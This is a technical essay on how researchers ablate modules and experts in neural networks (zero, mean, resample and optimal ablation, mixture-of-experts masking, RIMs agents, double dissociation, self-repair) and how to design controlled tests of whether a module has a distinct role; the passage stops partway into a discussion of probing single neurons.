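The simplest way to switch a module off is to replace its output with zeros. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero need not be a neutral value for the network. Suppose a module's output is a single number that varies between 9 and 11. Replacing it with zero removes the information about the input and also gives the rest of the network a value that never occurred in training, which may cause further errors. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the harm from a misleading replacement "spoofing".

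Other replacements reduce the spoofing. Mean ablation uses the module's average output, which might be 10 in this example. Resample ablation uses the module's output on some other, randomly chosen input. That value is realistic but may be false, since the network could receive 11 where 9 belonged. Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which searches for the constant that does the least damage:

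a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the intact network's output on input x, M(x, a) is its output with the module's value fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than a*. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average damage can't be lower than that of the best constant. Any damage beyond that of a* therefore comes from spoofing.

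The choice of replacement value makes a large difference. Li and Janson tested GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences it had to complete with the correct one of two names. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeros, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as the mean. So for a typical component, nearly nine tenths of the damage measured with zeros came from the zeros themselves.

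Those components run on every input. A zero is less unusual in a network with competitive routing, because an expert that loses always contributes exactly zero. But a layer with three winners always receives three contributions, and zeroing one leaves only two. If the winners' weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, zeroing the first expert halves the total weight, and the layer's output will usually shrink. Wang and colleagues rescaled the remaining weights after masking, which here would turn 0.3 and 0.2 into 0.6 and 0.4. Without rescaling, some of the damage may come from the weaker signal rather than the absence of that particular expert.

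In a RIMs network, a researcher can also freeze a module, which is more natural because the network already freezes modules that lose the competition. Goyal and colleagues compute an update for every module and then use a mask of ones and zeros to select which updates take effect, so changing a module's 1 to a 0 freezes it. Suppose one module of a MemoryS13Random agent stores the object the agent sees at the start. If a researcher freezes that module halfway down the hallway, the other modules can still read the object from it, and the agent may choose correctly. Freezing therefore tests whether the module needs to keep taking in new input. Setting the module's state to zero erases the memory, which tests whether the network needs anything the module holds.

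### Letting the runner-up step in

Zeroing a winning module's output after the competition leaves its place empty, whereas blocking the module beforehand lets the next-ranked module take its place. In *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking*, Sharma, Godbole and Shrivastava (2026) blocked experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by setting their router scores to a large negative number, so the router chose its eight winners from the rest. They counted how often blocked experts still won and accepted a run only if the count was zero.

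When a module is turned off and its place is left empty, the damage to the network's performance reflects what the module was contributing. If other modules take its place, the damage instead reflects how much worse the network does with them, so turning off a module that contributes a great deal may do no damage if the runner-up does the same job.

But the runner-up isn't necessarily the best substitute. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, point out that the training loss measures only the route the router took, so training doesn't directly test whether the expert ranked ninth would have done better than the one ranked twentieth. When they retrained only the final layer's router in two language models, the models' success on competition mathematics changed. A large drop in performance after blocking an expert may therefore mean either that no other expert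 can do its job or that the router ranks the alternatives badly.

These choices may explain why two recent studies seem to disagree about which layers are fragile. Engmann and colleagues studied OLMoE, which has 16 layers and activates eight of 64 experts in each. At one token position in one layer at a time, they zeroed the seven winners with the highest router weights and left their places empty. This raised the average loss by at most 0.083 nats in the early and middle layers they tested, but by 0.431 nats in the last layer. Sharma and colleagues found that late layers were the least affected. They had Qwen3.6 translate computer programs between languages while they blocked the 40% of experts with the smallest parameters. Blocking them in the first ten layers left 64 of 100 outputs valid and close to the original, compared with 80 of 100 for the last ten.

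The results are compatible. Engmann and colleagues removed the experts that the router favoured most, while Sharma and colleagues removed experts with small parameters and let others replace them throughout the text. The late layers of Qwen3.6 could have many interchangeable experts and still need eight good ones at a time. The models also differ, so it isn't clear how much of the difference in results comes from the method.

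### What counts as damage

After turning off modules, researchers can measure the damage inside the network, in its output, or in its success at a task. Engmann and colleagues recorded both how far a removal moved the layer's output vector and how much it changed the loss. A removal can move the vector far but change the loss only slightly.

Turning off seven winning experts in OLMoE's last layer raised the average loss by 0.431 nats, but the median rise was below 0.02. At the worst 5% of positions, the loss rose by at least 2.6 nats, so the probability of the correct next token fell to less than a thirteenth of its original value. Removing the experts therefore had little effect at most positions and a large effect at a few, which the average alone doesn't show.

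Sharma and colleagues compared each translation with the intact model's translation, not with a correct answer. Their score therefore measures how much the model's behaviour changed, whether or not the translation got worse. When they looked through some of the outputs that had counted as bad, they found acceptable programs that were written differently.

The number of steps an agent takes to finish an episode is hard to interpret without the success rate, because a failed episode can be short. In LavaCrossingS9N1, one of the Meta-RIMs environments, the episode ends as soon as the agent touches lava, so an agent that walked straight into the lava would appear very fast.

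### Meta-RIMs with three, two and one active modules

Madan and colleagues used this measure when they switched off active modules in a trained Meta-RIMs agent. Normally three of its five modules are active. The researchers randomly deactivated one of the three, then two, and counted the frames, or time steps, that the agent took over 20 episodes.

| Active modules | Frames | Ratio to intact agent | Frames per episode, if the counts are totals |
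|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 192 | 1 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 243 | 1.27 | 12.2 |
| 1 | 2,179 | 11.3 | 109 |

Turning off one active module added 51 frames to the agent's time, an increase of 27%. Turning off a second added another 1,936 frames, so the agent took more than 11 times as long as it had with neither turned off.

The number of active modules fell from three to two to one, so no module that had lost the competition replaced one that was turned off. Average usage per module must have fallen from 60% to 40% and then to 20%. The agent therefore had fewer modules updating at each step, in addition to missing the specific ones that were turned off.

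Madan and colleagues write in the main text that they randomly turn off a subset of the active modules. In the caption, they write that they turn off modules that win the competition, and they mention a special role for winners. The two descriptions are compatible because active modules are winners. But because the choice was random, the experiment didn't single out any module, such as the one that was always active near the goal. They also don't say whether they made a new random choice at every step or kept the same modules off for a whole episode. A new choice at every step would give each module regular chances to update its memory, while keeping the same modules off could cut them off from the input entirely. They don't say whether an inactive module's state was frozen or set to zero, or which environment the agent was in.

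It is also unclear whether the frame counts are totals over the 20 episodes or averages per episode, though the ratios are the same either way. Totals seem more likely, because an average of 2,179 steps would require a step limit at least that high, which would be a lot for a small grid world.

Even if the counts are totals, the last one could reflect quite different behaviour. The agent might have slowed down in every episode, taking about 109 steps instead of ten, or it might have failed in a few episodes and run into the step limit. If the limit were 500 steps, four failures would account for 2,000 frames, leaving 179 for the other 16 episodes, or about 11 each, which is almost as fast as before. The success rate would show which of these happened.

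The result shows that the trained agent depends on its winners being able to update. In this test, it coped fairly well with two of them but badly with one. Madan and colleagues take this as further support for the specific roles of the active modules. The result is good evidence that the winners matter as a group, but the small effect of the first removal does not fit well with specific roles. If each of the three winners did an indispensable job of its own, losing any of them should have hurt the agent badly. Either the remaining two could do much of the missing module's work, or that work was needed on only a few steps.

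### Masking the top experts in DeepSeekMoE

Dai and colleagues ran an early test of this kind, with replacement, on a language model, their 2-billion-parameter DeepSeekMoE from 2024. Each layer had 63 small competing experts, from which the router chose seven for each token, plus a shared expert that processed every token. For each token, they masked a certain proportion of the competing experts, starting with those the router ranked highest, and let the router choose from the rest.

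The DeepSeekMoE paper compared its model's result with that of an enlarged version of GShard, an older design with 16 larger experts per layer and two winners. Before any experts were masked, both models had a loss of 1.808 on the Pile, a large collection of text, so neither started with an advantage. Masking the same proportion of experts in each model also removes a similar share of the winners. For example, masking one sixteenth of the experts removes one of GShard's two winners and about four of DeepSeekMoE's seven.

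DeepSeekMoE's loss rose more than GShard's, even though its shared expert kept working throughout. Dai and colleagues consider the larger rise a good result. They conclude that DeepSeekMoE's competing experts are less redundant, because GShard's remaining experts could make up for the missing ones more easily.

Lower redundancy is a plausible explanation, but the experts' weights may also have contributed. In the published equations, an expert's weight is its softmax share among all the competing experts, and the selected experts' shares aren't rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the top seven experts have a combined share of 0.5 and the next seven a combined share of 0.2. If Dai and colleagues masked the top seven after calculating the shares, the replacements would have only 40% of the usual combined weight. Performance would then drop more in a model whose router gave its top experts a much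 larger share, even if the replacements were just as capable. Masking before the softmax would avoid this, but the description of the experiment doesn't make clear which they did.

The test also removes different experts for each token, so while it can show that a model's most active experts are hard to replace in general, it can't show that any one of them has a role people could describe.

*Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) follows up Dai and colleagues' question about redundancy but does not remove experts, arguing that such tests are too coarse to reveal fine patterns of redundancy and take too much computation to run on many experts. Qwen3.6 has 10,240 experts, so testing each one alone takes 10,240 runs, and testing every pair would take more than 52 million.

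### Removing the shared expert

In a separate test, Dai and colleagues disabled the shared expert in each layer and let the router activate eight competing experts instead of seven, which kept the amount of computation the same. The loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414 nats, which means that the probability the model gave to the correct next token fell, on (geometric) average, to about 55% of its earlier level. The model was then worse than an ordinary network without experts that had a tenth of the parameters and was trained on the same text, which had a loss of 2.060.

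Dai and colleagues infer that the shared expert holds fundamental knowledge that the competing experts lack, but co-adaptation could also explain some or all of the damage. Throughout training, the competing experts learned to add to the shared expert's output or to correct it, so removing it may have made their own contributions wrong as well. The result does show that an extra competing expert can't replace the shared one in this trained model.

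In the same paper, a standard GShard model with no shared expert, and with the same number of parameters in total and per token, reached a loss of 1.867. A network trained without a shared expert from the start can evidently learn most of what this network needed its shared expert for, so the task doesn't require one, even though it is essential to this network.

### One module missing from a video predictor

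Goyal and colleagues hoped for the opposite outcome, in which the modules are not co-adapted, so masking one hardly affects the network's overall behaviour. They trained RIMs networks on videos of handwritten digits that move around and bounce off the walls. Each network received five real frames and then produced the next 25, feeding its own predictions back in as input. They repeated this with each module masked in turn.

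The outcome depended on how many modules were active at a time. The researchers tried networks of four modules with two or three active, and networks of five modules with two, three or four active. They found that sparse activation was necessary, and gave the networks with three of four, three of five and four of five modules active as examples of co-adaptation.

This may be because a module can come to depend more on another module the more reliably that module is present during training. If the winners were random, the chance that any particular other module was active alongside a given winner would be a quarter with two of five modules active, half with three, and three quarters with four. This chance is at most a third in the networks with two active modules, and at least half in all the co-adapted examples. Real winners aren't random, though, and modules that always win together could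 become co-adapted even in a sparse network.

The Meta-RIMs agent activates three of five modules, as does one of the co-adapted networks. The task and training were different, so the agent's modules aren't necessarily co-adapted. But the similarity is a reason to take co-adaptation seriously as an explanation for the jump from 243 frames to 2,179.

The evidence from the digit videos is weaker than a measurement would be, because Goyal and colleagues compared the predicted frames by eye and gave no error figures for the masked networks. Each prediction also becomes the next input, so a small mistake in an early frame can grow over the remaining ones, which makes it harder to judge how much damage the missing module did directly. They tried similar masking on several other designs, including LSTMs and transformers, and report that none produced anything meaningful afterwards. They suspect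 this is partly because those networks are homogeneous. That is plausible, but such networks have no obvious equivalent of a module, so it is hard to know whether the masking removed a comparable amount.

### When a large drop is good news

Dai and colleagues welcomed a large drop in performance because they wanted each expert to be hard for the others to replace. Goyal and colleagues also wanted specialised modules, but they hoped to avoid a large drop, because each module was meant to work without the others and losing one should not disrupt the rest. Madan and colleagues, like Dai and colleagues, expected a large drop, because they wanted to show that the active modules were doing something important.

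A module can be hard to replace even if the other modules work without it. Suppose a video shows two digits, one module follows each digit, and the prediction error is 10 for each digit. If the modules have separate roles, masking the first module might raise the error on its own digit to 50 and leave the other at 10. In a co-adapted network, masking the same module might raise both errors to 30. The total error is 60 in both cases, so the total alone can't show whether the modules have separate roles or depend on each other.

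If the modules were redundant, both errors would stay at 10. This network would do best by Goyal and colleagues' standard, taken literally, even though neither module has a role of its own. The co-adapted network would do as well as the one with separate roles by Dai and colleagues' standard. A researcher has to record the error on each digit separately to tell the three networks apart.

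## Telling a distinct role from general damage

An agent may get worse at everything when it loses any working module. To tell this general damage from the loss of a distinct role, a researcher has to compare at least two modules in at least two kinds of situation.

Neuropsychologists, who study the effects of brain injuries, look for a pattern called a double dissociation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (2023) gives the textbook example. Damage to Broca's area impairs producing speech but not understanding it, and damage to Wernicke's area does the reverse.

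The table shows the same pattern with invented numbers for two navigation agents, one with modules A and B and the other with modules C and D. It gives the drop in the share of correct actions after removing each module.

| Module removed | Drop near the goal (points) | Drop elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 28 |
| C | 17 | 17 |
| D | 17 | 17 |

If each agent took half its actions near the goal, removing any of the four would lower overall performance by about 17 points. But only A and B show a double dissociation. Removing C or D does equal harm everywhere, so their rows give no evidence that they have different roles.

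The row for A isn't enough without the row for B. Actions near the goal might simply be harder, so that losing any module would cost more there. Removing B costs only 6 points near the goal, which rules this out. Both rows can go into a single number:

(30 − 5) − (6 − 28) = 47

The result for C and D is 0. It would also be 0 if removing either A or B lowered performance by 30 points near the goal and 5 elsewhere, even though the two drops in each row would then differ by 25 points.

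The test has to damage the network, because measuring activity alone can lead to a different conclusion. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* compares two unrelated tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks of tanh neurons, 30% of neurons looked specialised for one task, judging by their activity. But when the researchers removed groups of neurons chosen by their activity, the index of double dissociation was 0.00, because the harm to the other task outweighed the selective effect.

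### A dissociation doesn't name the job

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand, the processor of an early Atari games console. They simulated the chip, removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games. Of the 3,510 transistors, 1,565 had no effect when removed, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the other 385 stopped one or two.

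Transistors carry out parts of simple operations such as addition, and a game fails if it needs an operation that the damaged chip can't do. Damaging one transistor can therefore stop only Donkey Kong, and damaging another can stop only Space Invaders. This is a perfect double dissociation, even though neither transistor is specialised for a game. Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to call the first a "Donkey Kong transistor", and they doubt that such findings would carry over to other games. They think the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation.

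Like a game, "near the goal" is a category of situation that requires several abilities. An agent about to reach the goal has to recognise an object, turn towards it and step forward, and a module that matters there may do any of these. *Systemic neuropsychology* (2026) also objects that double dissociations can arise in distributed networks with no separable parts. This objection matters less when the designers have drawn the boundaries between modules themselves. Still, a double dissociation shows only that two modules contribute differently to two sets of situations, and researchers have to find out separately what each contributes.

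Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026) show in *Beyond Routing* how easily a module's role can be mislabelled. They trained image networks in which a router picks two of several experts, then bypassed the router and sent every image through every expert. The photographs that produced one expert's strongest responses suggested that it specialised in deer. On a much broader collection, with 1,854 kinds of object, it responded most strongly to grainy, finely textured images. Removing such an expert might well hurt recognition of deer more than recognition of trucks, so someone who tested only those two classes would call it the deer expert.

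The labels are also incomplete. They describe each image by 66 qualities that people use to judge how similar objects are. In a network with four experts, these qualities explained 42% to 54% of the variation in the router's scores but only about 13% to 20% of the variation in how strongly the experts responded. Running every image through every expert also tests experts on images they would never normally receive, so some of the measured preferences may not matter when the network runs as usual.

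### Selective parts and overall accuracy

An older dispute about single units in image classifiers turned on what to measure after a removal. A unit here is a neuron or a feature map (a group of neurons that look for the same pattern across an image), so it is much smaller than a module. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave each unit a selectivity score:

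(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activity on its favourite class and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else scores 0.5. They then removed units one at a time and measured the loss over all classes.

Selectivity predicted the damage poorly. In a network trained on small photographs the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less, though most of this correlation came from the early layers. The results were similar when mutual information between a unit's activity and the class replaced the selectivity score. This is a reason not to treat high mutual information as evidence that a competing module matters.

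Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy hides the effect of removing a unit on individual classes. They studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point drop in one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Removing more selective units caused larger accuracy drops in the worst-hit class.

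The worst-affected of 365 classes will lose some accuracy after any change to a network, so the size of the largest drop is weak evidence of a distinct role by itself. The match between the damaged classes and what the units responded to is more convincing. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing the five units that mattered most to a class cut its accuracy by about 28%, while removing randomly chosen units as a baseline made almost no difference.

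Both findings can be true, and together they are a reason to record damage by class or by situation. But even a clear selective effect only describes one trained network. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that when researchers remove a unit, the rest of the network has already learned to work with it. They instead discouraged selective units during training by adding a term to the loss. In one network they cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and in another, accuracy rose by more than two points. So a trained network may need its bed unit even though another network could learn the same task without one.

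### Removing one SCM module at a time

Rossigneux and Haroun tested networks with four competing modules in each of the hidden layers fc2 and fc3. They assigned each class to its dominant module, switched off one module at a time, and compared the drop in accuracy on that module's own classes with the drop on all other classes.

| Network | Layer | Drop on own classes | Drop on other classes | Gap | Effective number of owners |
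|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCM | fc2 | 22.38 | 11.39 | 10.99 | 3.99 |
| Clustered | fc2 | 37.40 | 15.50 | 21.90 | 2.48 |
| Ordinary | fc2 | 32.22 | 21.64 | 10.58 | 3.39 |
| SCM | fc3 | 27.32 | 9.17 | 18.15 | 3.99 |
| Clustered | fc3 | 24.48 | 10.59 | 13.89 | 1.71 |
| Ordinary | fc3 | 19.90 | 13.13 | 6.77 | 3.32 |

SCM's gap at fc2 was 10.99 points, but the ordinary network, which has no competition, had a gap of 10.58, so SCM's gap is not good evidence of distinct roles. In the ordinary network, each class belongs to the block of neurons that responds to it most strongly. Removing that block usually removes the largest part of the layer's signal for the class, so this tends to hurt that class more than others even if the division into blocks is arbitrary. All four of the ordinary network's blocks had a positive gap at fc2, ranging from 7.29 to 13.70 points.

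The clustered network, whose training penalised connections between blocks, had a gap about twice as large as SCM's, so the gap at fc2 is no reason to credit competition. SCM does somewhat better on the ratio of the two drops. Its modules' own classes lost about twice as much as the other classes, compared with one and a half times in the ordinary network.

The results at fc3 favour competition more clearly. SCM's gap of 18.15 is about 2.7 times the ordinary network's 6.77 and larger than the clustered network's 13.89.

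Part of SCM's gap may come from the routing rule, though. When only one module runs per image, removing a module should affect only the images it would have won, which come mostly from its own classes. If no other module processes those images, a gap will appear even if all four modules compute the same function. Letting the runner-up take over would remove this effect, since an identical runner-up would do just as well. Rossigneux and Haroun don't say whether they did this.

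The drop in accuracy on other classes suggests that removing a module also affected images it had not won. This network's mutual information at fc2 was 0.615 nats, which corresponds to a class's main module winning about 78% of its images and each other module winning about 7%, if the remaining images are split evenly. With an overall accuracy of 59%, removing a module that affected only the images it won could lower accuracy on the other classes by about 4 points, but it fell by 11.39. This may be because the Gaussian ring lets modules share neurons, so removing one module may damage its neighbours.

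### What balanced ownership adds

Each of SCM's four modules owned 23 to 28 of the 100 classes at both layers. In the clustered network, one module owned 69 classes at fc2 and 86 at fc3. A module that owns 86 classes is closer to doing the whole task than to having a distinct role in it.

General damage alone can also produce a gap when modules own unequal numbers of classes. Suppose removing one module lowers the score on every class by 30 points, and removing any of the other three lowers it by 5, so no module is specialised for any class. If the first module owns 69 classes and the others own 12, 16 and 3, the average drop is about 22.3 points on own classes and 7.6 on other classes. The gap is about 14.7 points because the most damaging module owns most of the classes, so its 30-point drops dominate the own-class average. If every module owned 25 classes, both averages would be 11.25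 and the gap would be 0.

Each module in the clustered network had a positive gap on its own, so the network's gap isn't only an effect of averaging. The largest module gap, 55.02 points, came from a module that owned three classes. SCM's modules owned nearly equal numbers of classes, so its averages are easier to trust and each module's result is based on a reasonable number of classes.

All six rows come from a single random seed, so we can't tell how much the gaps vary between training runs. Other SCM measurements varied quite a lot across runs. For example, the mutual information at fc2 averaged 0.649 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.128. The 0.41-point difference between the SCM and ordinary gaps at fc2 is therefore best ignored, and the larger difference at fc3 needs to be replicated.

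The average over "other classes" also leaves out part of a double dissociation. Removing module 1 might lower accuracy by 20 points on module 2's classes and barely change it on the classes of modules 3 and 4, which would suggest that modules 1 and 2 share a job. A four-by-four table, with a row for each removed module and a column for each module's classes, would show this.

### Running the wrong number of modules

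A network may also do worse because more or fewer modules are active than in training. SCM is a clear example because the network did worse when modules were added and none were removed. With competing modules in both fc2 and fc3, the network scored 59.42% with one module active per layer, as in training, and 36.24% with all four active in both layers.

The harm was much smaller when only one layer had competition. Accuracy fell from 58.06% to 53.54% with competition only in fc2, and from 59.12% to 55.90% with competition only in fc3. These losses add up to less than 8 points, while the network with competition in both layers lost 23 points. The extra activity in fc2 probably disturbs fc3, which then adds extra activity of its own.

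The harm must come from what the extra modules add, not from a stronger signal. The fully connected layers in this network have no bias terms, so doubling the output of fc2 would double every class's score and leave the prediction unchanged. The classification loss never trained the extra modules on images where they lost the competition, so nothing made their output useful on those images.

The opposite change also does harm. Rossigneux and Haroun trained a version with the routing loss but with all modules active, and it performed badly when they ran it with one module per layer. Its modules had come to favour different classes but had not learned to work without the others.

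The Meta-RIMs agent trained with three active modules and took 2,179 frames with only one. Some of that slowdown could come from running with an unfamiliar number of active modules, regardless of what the missing modules did. The simplest control is to replace the switched-off module with the next-ranked one, which keeps three active. Researchers could also train a second agent with the number of winners varying between one and three, so that none of these settings is new to it. If they leave a place empty, they should compare the result with leaving a different winner's place empty at the same step, so that the same number of modules is active in both cases.

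### When other parts adjust

Removing a module can also make it look less important than it is. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. They replaced one layer's output with its output on a different statement, then measured how much each later layer added to the score of the word the model had originally ranked highest.

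They distinguish a layer's direct effect, which is what it adds to the score when everything else stays fixed, from its total effect, which includes how later layers respond to its removal. Suppose a layer adds 10 to the score of the right word, and after its removal the later layers add 7 more than before. The direct effect of the removal is −10, but the total effect is only

−10 + 7 = −3

When a middle layer was disabled, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score on average. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn that a part may be important even if removing it causes only a small drop. Their model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts during training, so the later layers' ability to compensate doesn't depend on having trained with parts missing.

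Later layers compensated for the loss in two ways. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than usual, as a backup would. In other cases, late layers that normally lower the preferred word's score lowered it by less. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation was of the second kind.

If a backup takes over when a part is removed, the removed part wasn't the only one that could do its job. If a later part only stops cancelling its output, the removed part may have been the only one doing its job, and the total effect of removing it understates how much it did.

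A newer study suggests that cancelling is common even in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer has just added. The correction also grows with the size of the previous layer's contribution. Suppose a layer adds 10 to a score and the next one takes away 2. Removing the first layer's contribution also removes most of the correction, so the score falls by about 8 rather than 10, even though no other layer has taken over the missing job. This may explain part of what looks like self-repair, and why models respond this way even though nobody removes their layers in normal use.

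These studies concern layers that run one after another, but the competing modules of a RIMs agent can adjust in similar ways because they read one another's states at every step. To measure a module's direct effect, a researcher can record the states of all the modules in the intact agent, change only that module's state, and pass the full set of states to the part of the network that picks the action. Removing the module and letting the others respond gives the total effect. If the direct effect is large and the total effect is small, the researcher can look at which other modules changed. If one of them is compensating, switching it off as well should do more damage than expected from removing each one separately.

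### Values the network has never met

In Li and Janson's tests on GPT-2, setting components to zero did much more damage than setting them to their average values. Morcos and colleagues found the opposite in a convolutional image network, where setting feature maps to their average activity did significantly more damage than setting them to zero.

The likely reason is that different values are normal in the two networks. The image network's units output zero whenever their input is negative, so later layers received many zeros during training. A map that shows its average activity at every point, whatever the image, would be more unusual. No replacement value is therefore safe for every network, and a researcher should check how often the chosen value occurs when the network runs normally.

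The best control is to repeat the test with several replacements for A's output, such as zeros, averages and outputs borrowed from other episodes. If removing A hurts mainly near the goal with all of them, an odd replacement value is an unlikely explanation. Comparing situations also helps, because an odd value that disturbs the network equally everywhere will raise both numbers in A's row and leave the difference between them unchanged. But an odd value may do more harm in some situations than in others. For example, a module's normal output may be further from zero near the goal than in the hallway, so replacing it with zeros would change it more near the goal.

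### Keeping the agent in the same states

A classifier receives the same images whether or not a module is missing, but an agent's actions determine what it sees next. After one wrong turn, an agent missing a module may spend the next 50 steps in a part of the maze that the intact agent never enters. Counting frames attributes all 50 steps to the missing module, even if the agent needed that module for only one decision.

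Recorded states solve most of this problem. The researcher runs the intact agent and saves, for every step, what it saw, the state of every module and the probability it gave to each action. They then restore each saved step, switch off a module and calculate the probabilities again. A simple measure of the change is

D = ½ Σ |p(a) − p′(a)|

where p(a) is the intact agent's probability for action a, p′(a) is the probability with the module off, and the sum runs over all actions. If the intact agent gives 0.9 to moving forward and 0.05 to each of two turns, and the ablated agent gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, then D is 0.3. In other words, 30% of the probability has moved to other actions.

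This measure can detect a change in probabilities that does no damage, because turning left and then moving forward may work as well as the reverse order. It can also miss delayed effects if the module is switched off for only one step, such as the loss of a memory the module would have stored. To detect these, the researcher can keep the module off over a longer stretch of recorded observations and calculate D at every step. They still need some live episodes to find out whether the changes make the agent fail.

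### A test for module 5

With these controls, researchers could test whether module 5 of the Meta-RIMs agent has a role near the goal in MemoryS13Random, as Madan and colleagues suggest. Their ablation couldn't test this because it switched off winning modules at random.

The researchers should define "near the goal" by position before they start, for example as within two squares of the matching object. Counting back from the end of the episode would fail in live runs because an ablated agent may never reach the end. They would then switch off module 5 only near the goal in one condition and only elsewhere in another.

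The module needs to be off for the same number of steps in both conditions. If two steps of a 15-step episode are near the goal, switching the module off everywhere else would cover 13 steps. The researchers should therefore pick two of those 13 at random, choosing only from steps that module 5 would have won.

Two more conditions are necessary, one that switches off a different winner near the goal and one that switches off a random winner at random times. The table shows the damage to expect under three explanations.

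| Switched off | Module 5 has a role near the goal | All winners contribute everywhere | Steps near the goal are fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module 5, near the goal | Large | Moderate | Large |
| Module 5, elsewhere | Small | Moderate | Small |
| Another winner, near the goal | Small | Moderate | Large |
| Random winner, random times | Small | Moderate | Small |

The first two rows can't show whether module 5 has a distinct role or the network is just fragile near the goal, so the third row is needed. The other module switched off in that row must be a winner near the goal. If module 2 loses there, its state is already frozen, so switching it off changes nothing, and module 5 would seem to have a distinct role only because the comparison was unfair. Three modules win at every step, so there are always two others suitable for the test.

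The researchers should run every condition twice, once with the removed module's place left empty and once with the next-ranked module filling it. If leaving the place empty does a lot of damage near the goal but filling it does almost none, the agent needs a third active module there, but it doesn't have to be module 5. Damage that persists with a replacement is better evidence of a distinct role, although the routing rule may have picked a poor substitute. The researchers can check this by trying each of the two losing modules in turn.

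A full double dissociation needs a second module with the opposite pattern. Module 2, which was active near the junction, is the obvious candidate. If each module has its own role, switching off module 2 should do more harm at the junction than near the goal, and switching off module 5 should do the reverse. The environment would need a longer walk between the two places. Otherwise, the effects of a removal at the junction could still be unfolding when the agent gets near the goal.

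It makes sense to start with recorded states, which are easy to collect and give a value of D for every step, and then to run live episodes and count successes. Twenty episodes per condition would be too few, because a fall in the success rate from 95% to 80% would be only about 1.5 standard errors and could easily occur by chance. With 200 episodes per condition, the same fall would be about 4.7 standard errors. An agent that had completely forgotten the object could still succeed in about half its episodes, because a guess at the junction is right half the time.

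If module 5 passes, changing the environment could help identify its role. The researchers could remove the wrong object, so that the agent still has to walk up to a goal but no longer has to choose between two objects. If switching off module 5 still does as much harm, its role probably involves approaching an object. If the harm disappears, its role more likely involves remembering or matching the object.

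A different module might favour the goal in another agent, or no module might, so the researchers would have to identify each new agent's candidate module in one batch of episodes and test it in another. If five agents each had such a module, that would be reasonable evidence that Meta-RIMs training tends to produce this role, whereas a single agent could have developed it by accident.

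## Applying the tests to experts in language models

A Meta-RIMs agent has five modules, few enough for a person to watch at once, and ten possible sets of winners. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of 48 layers, or 6,144 in all. Its router picks eight per layer for every token, which allows about 1.4 trillion possible sets in a single layer. Researchers can't inspect this many experts by eye, so they summarize the experts' activity as scores, remove experts in groups, and use other language models to describe them. They also have to decide what kind of role to look for, because text has no obvious equivalent of a door or a junction.

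### Subjects, tokens or operations

An expert might specialise in a broad subject such as biology, in particular tokens such as commas and the word "the", or in a narrow operation such as closing a bracket. Herbst and colleagues trace the dispute over which of these occurs to papers on the early open models. In 2024, "OLMoE: Open Mixture-of-Experts Language Models" reported that experts specialised by subject, as did Dai and colleagues for DeepSeekMoE. "Mixtral of Experts", published the same year, reported that routing in a model with eight large experts per layer mostly followed tokens and syntax.

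Each group may be right about its own model. Mixtral routes each token to two of its eight experts, so the average expert processes a quarter of all tokens and can hardly have a narrow role. OLMoE routes each token to eight of 64, so its average expert processes an eighth of all tokens, which leaves somewhat more room for experts to specialize by subject.

One argument that experts specialise in tokens rather than subjects is that routing settles early. *Ban&Pick* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that OLMoE's developers found about 60% of routing decisions had stabilised after 1% of the main training run. A model has learned little about biology or law by then, so its router probably relies on simpler features. But the experts keep learning from whatever the router sends them, so they may specialise in a subject long after the routing has settled.

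It is hard to tell from a log of winners whether routing depends on the token or the subject, because the two are correlated. Code is full of brackets, so an expert for brackets will win more often on code and look like a code expert. To separate the two, a researcher can give the model the same token in different contexts. Ternovtsii and Bilak tried the word "bank" in a sentence about a river and in one about finance. At the first of several routing steps, only 14% of the experts that processed the word in either sentence did so in both. This result comes from one word in one small model, but it is hard to explain if routing depends on the token alone.

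### What single neurons respond to

Herbst and colleagues first examined the neurons inside experts. A neuron that responds to one concept is easier to interpret than one that responds to several unrelated concepts. The researchers chose 58 concepts, such as verbs, loops in code, and subscripts in LaTeX (a language for typesetting mathematics), and collected 5,000 tokens for each, half of them examples of the concept. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise each concept from the activity of one to 64 neurons. They tested 12 models, six with experts and six dense ones, which have a single feed-forward network in each layer.

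They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision P, the share of the probe's positive answers that are right, with recall R, the share of true examples that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

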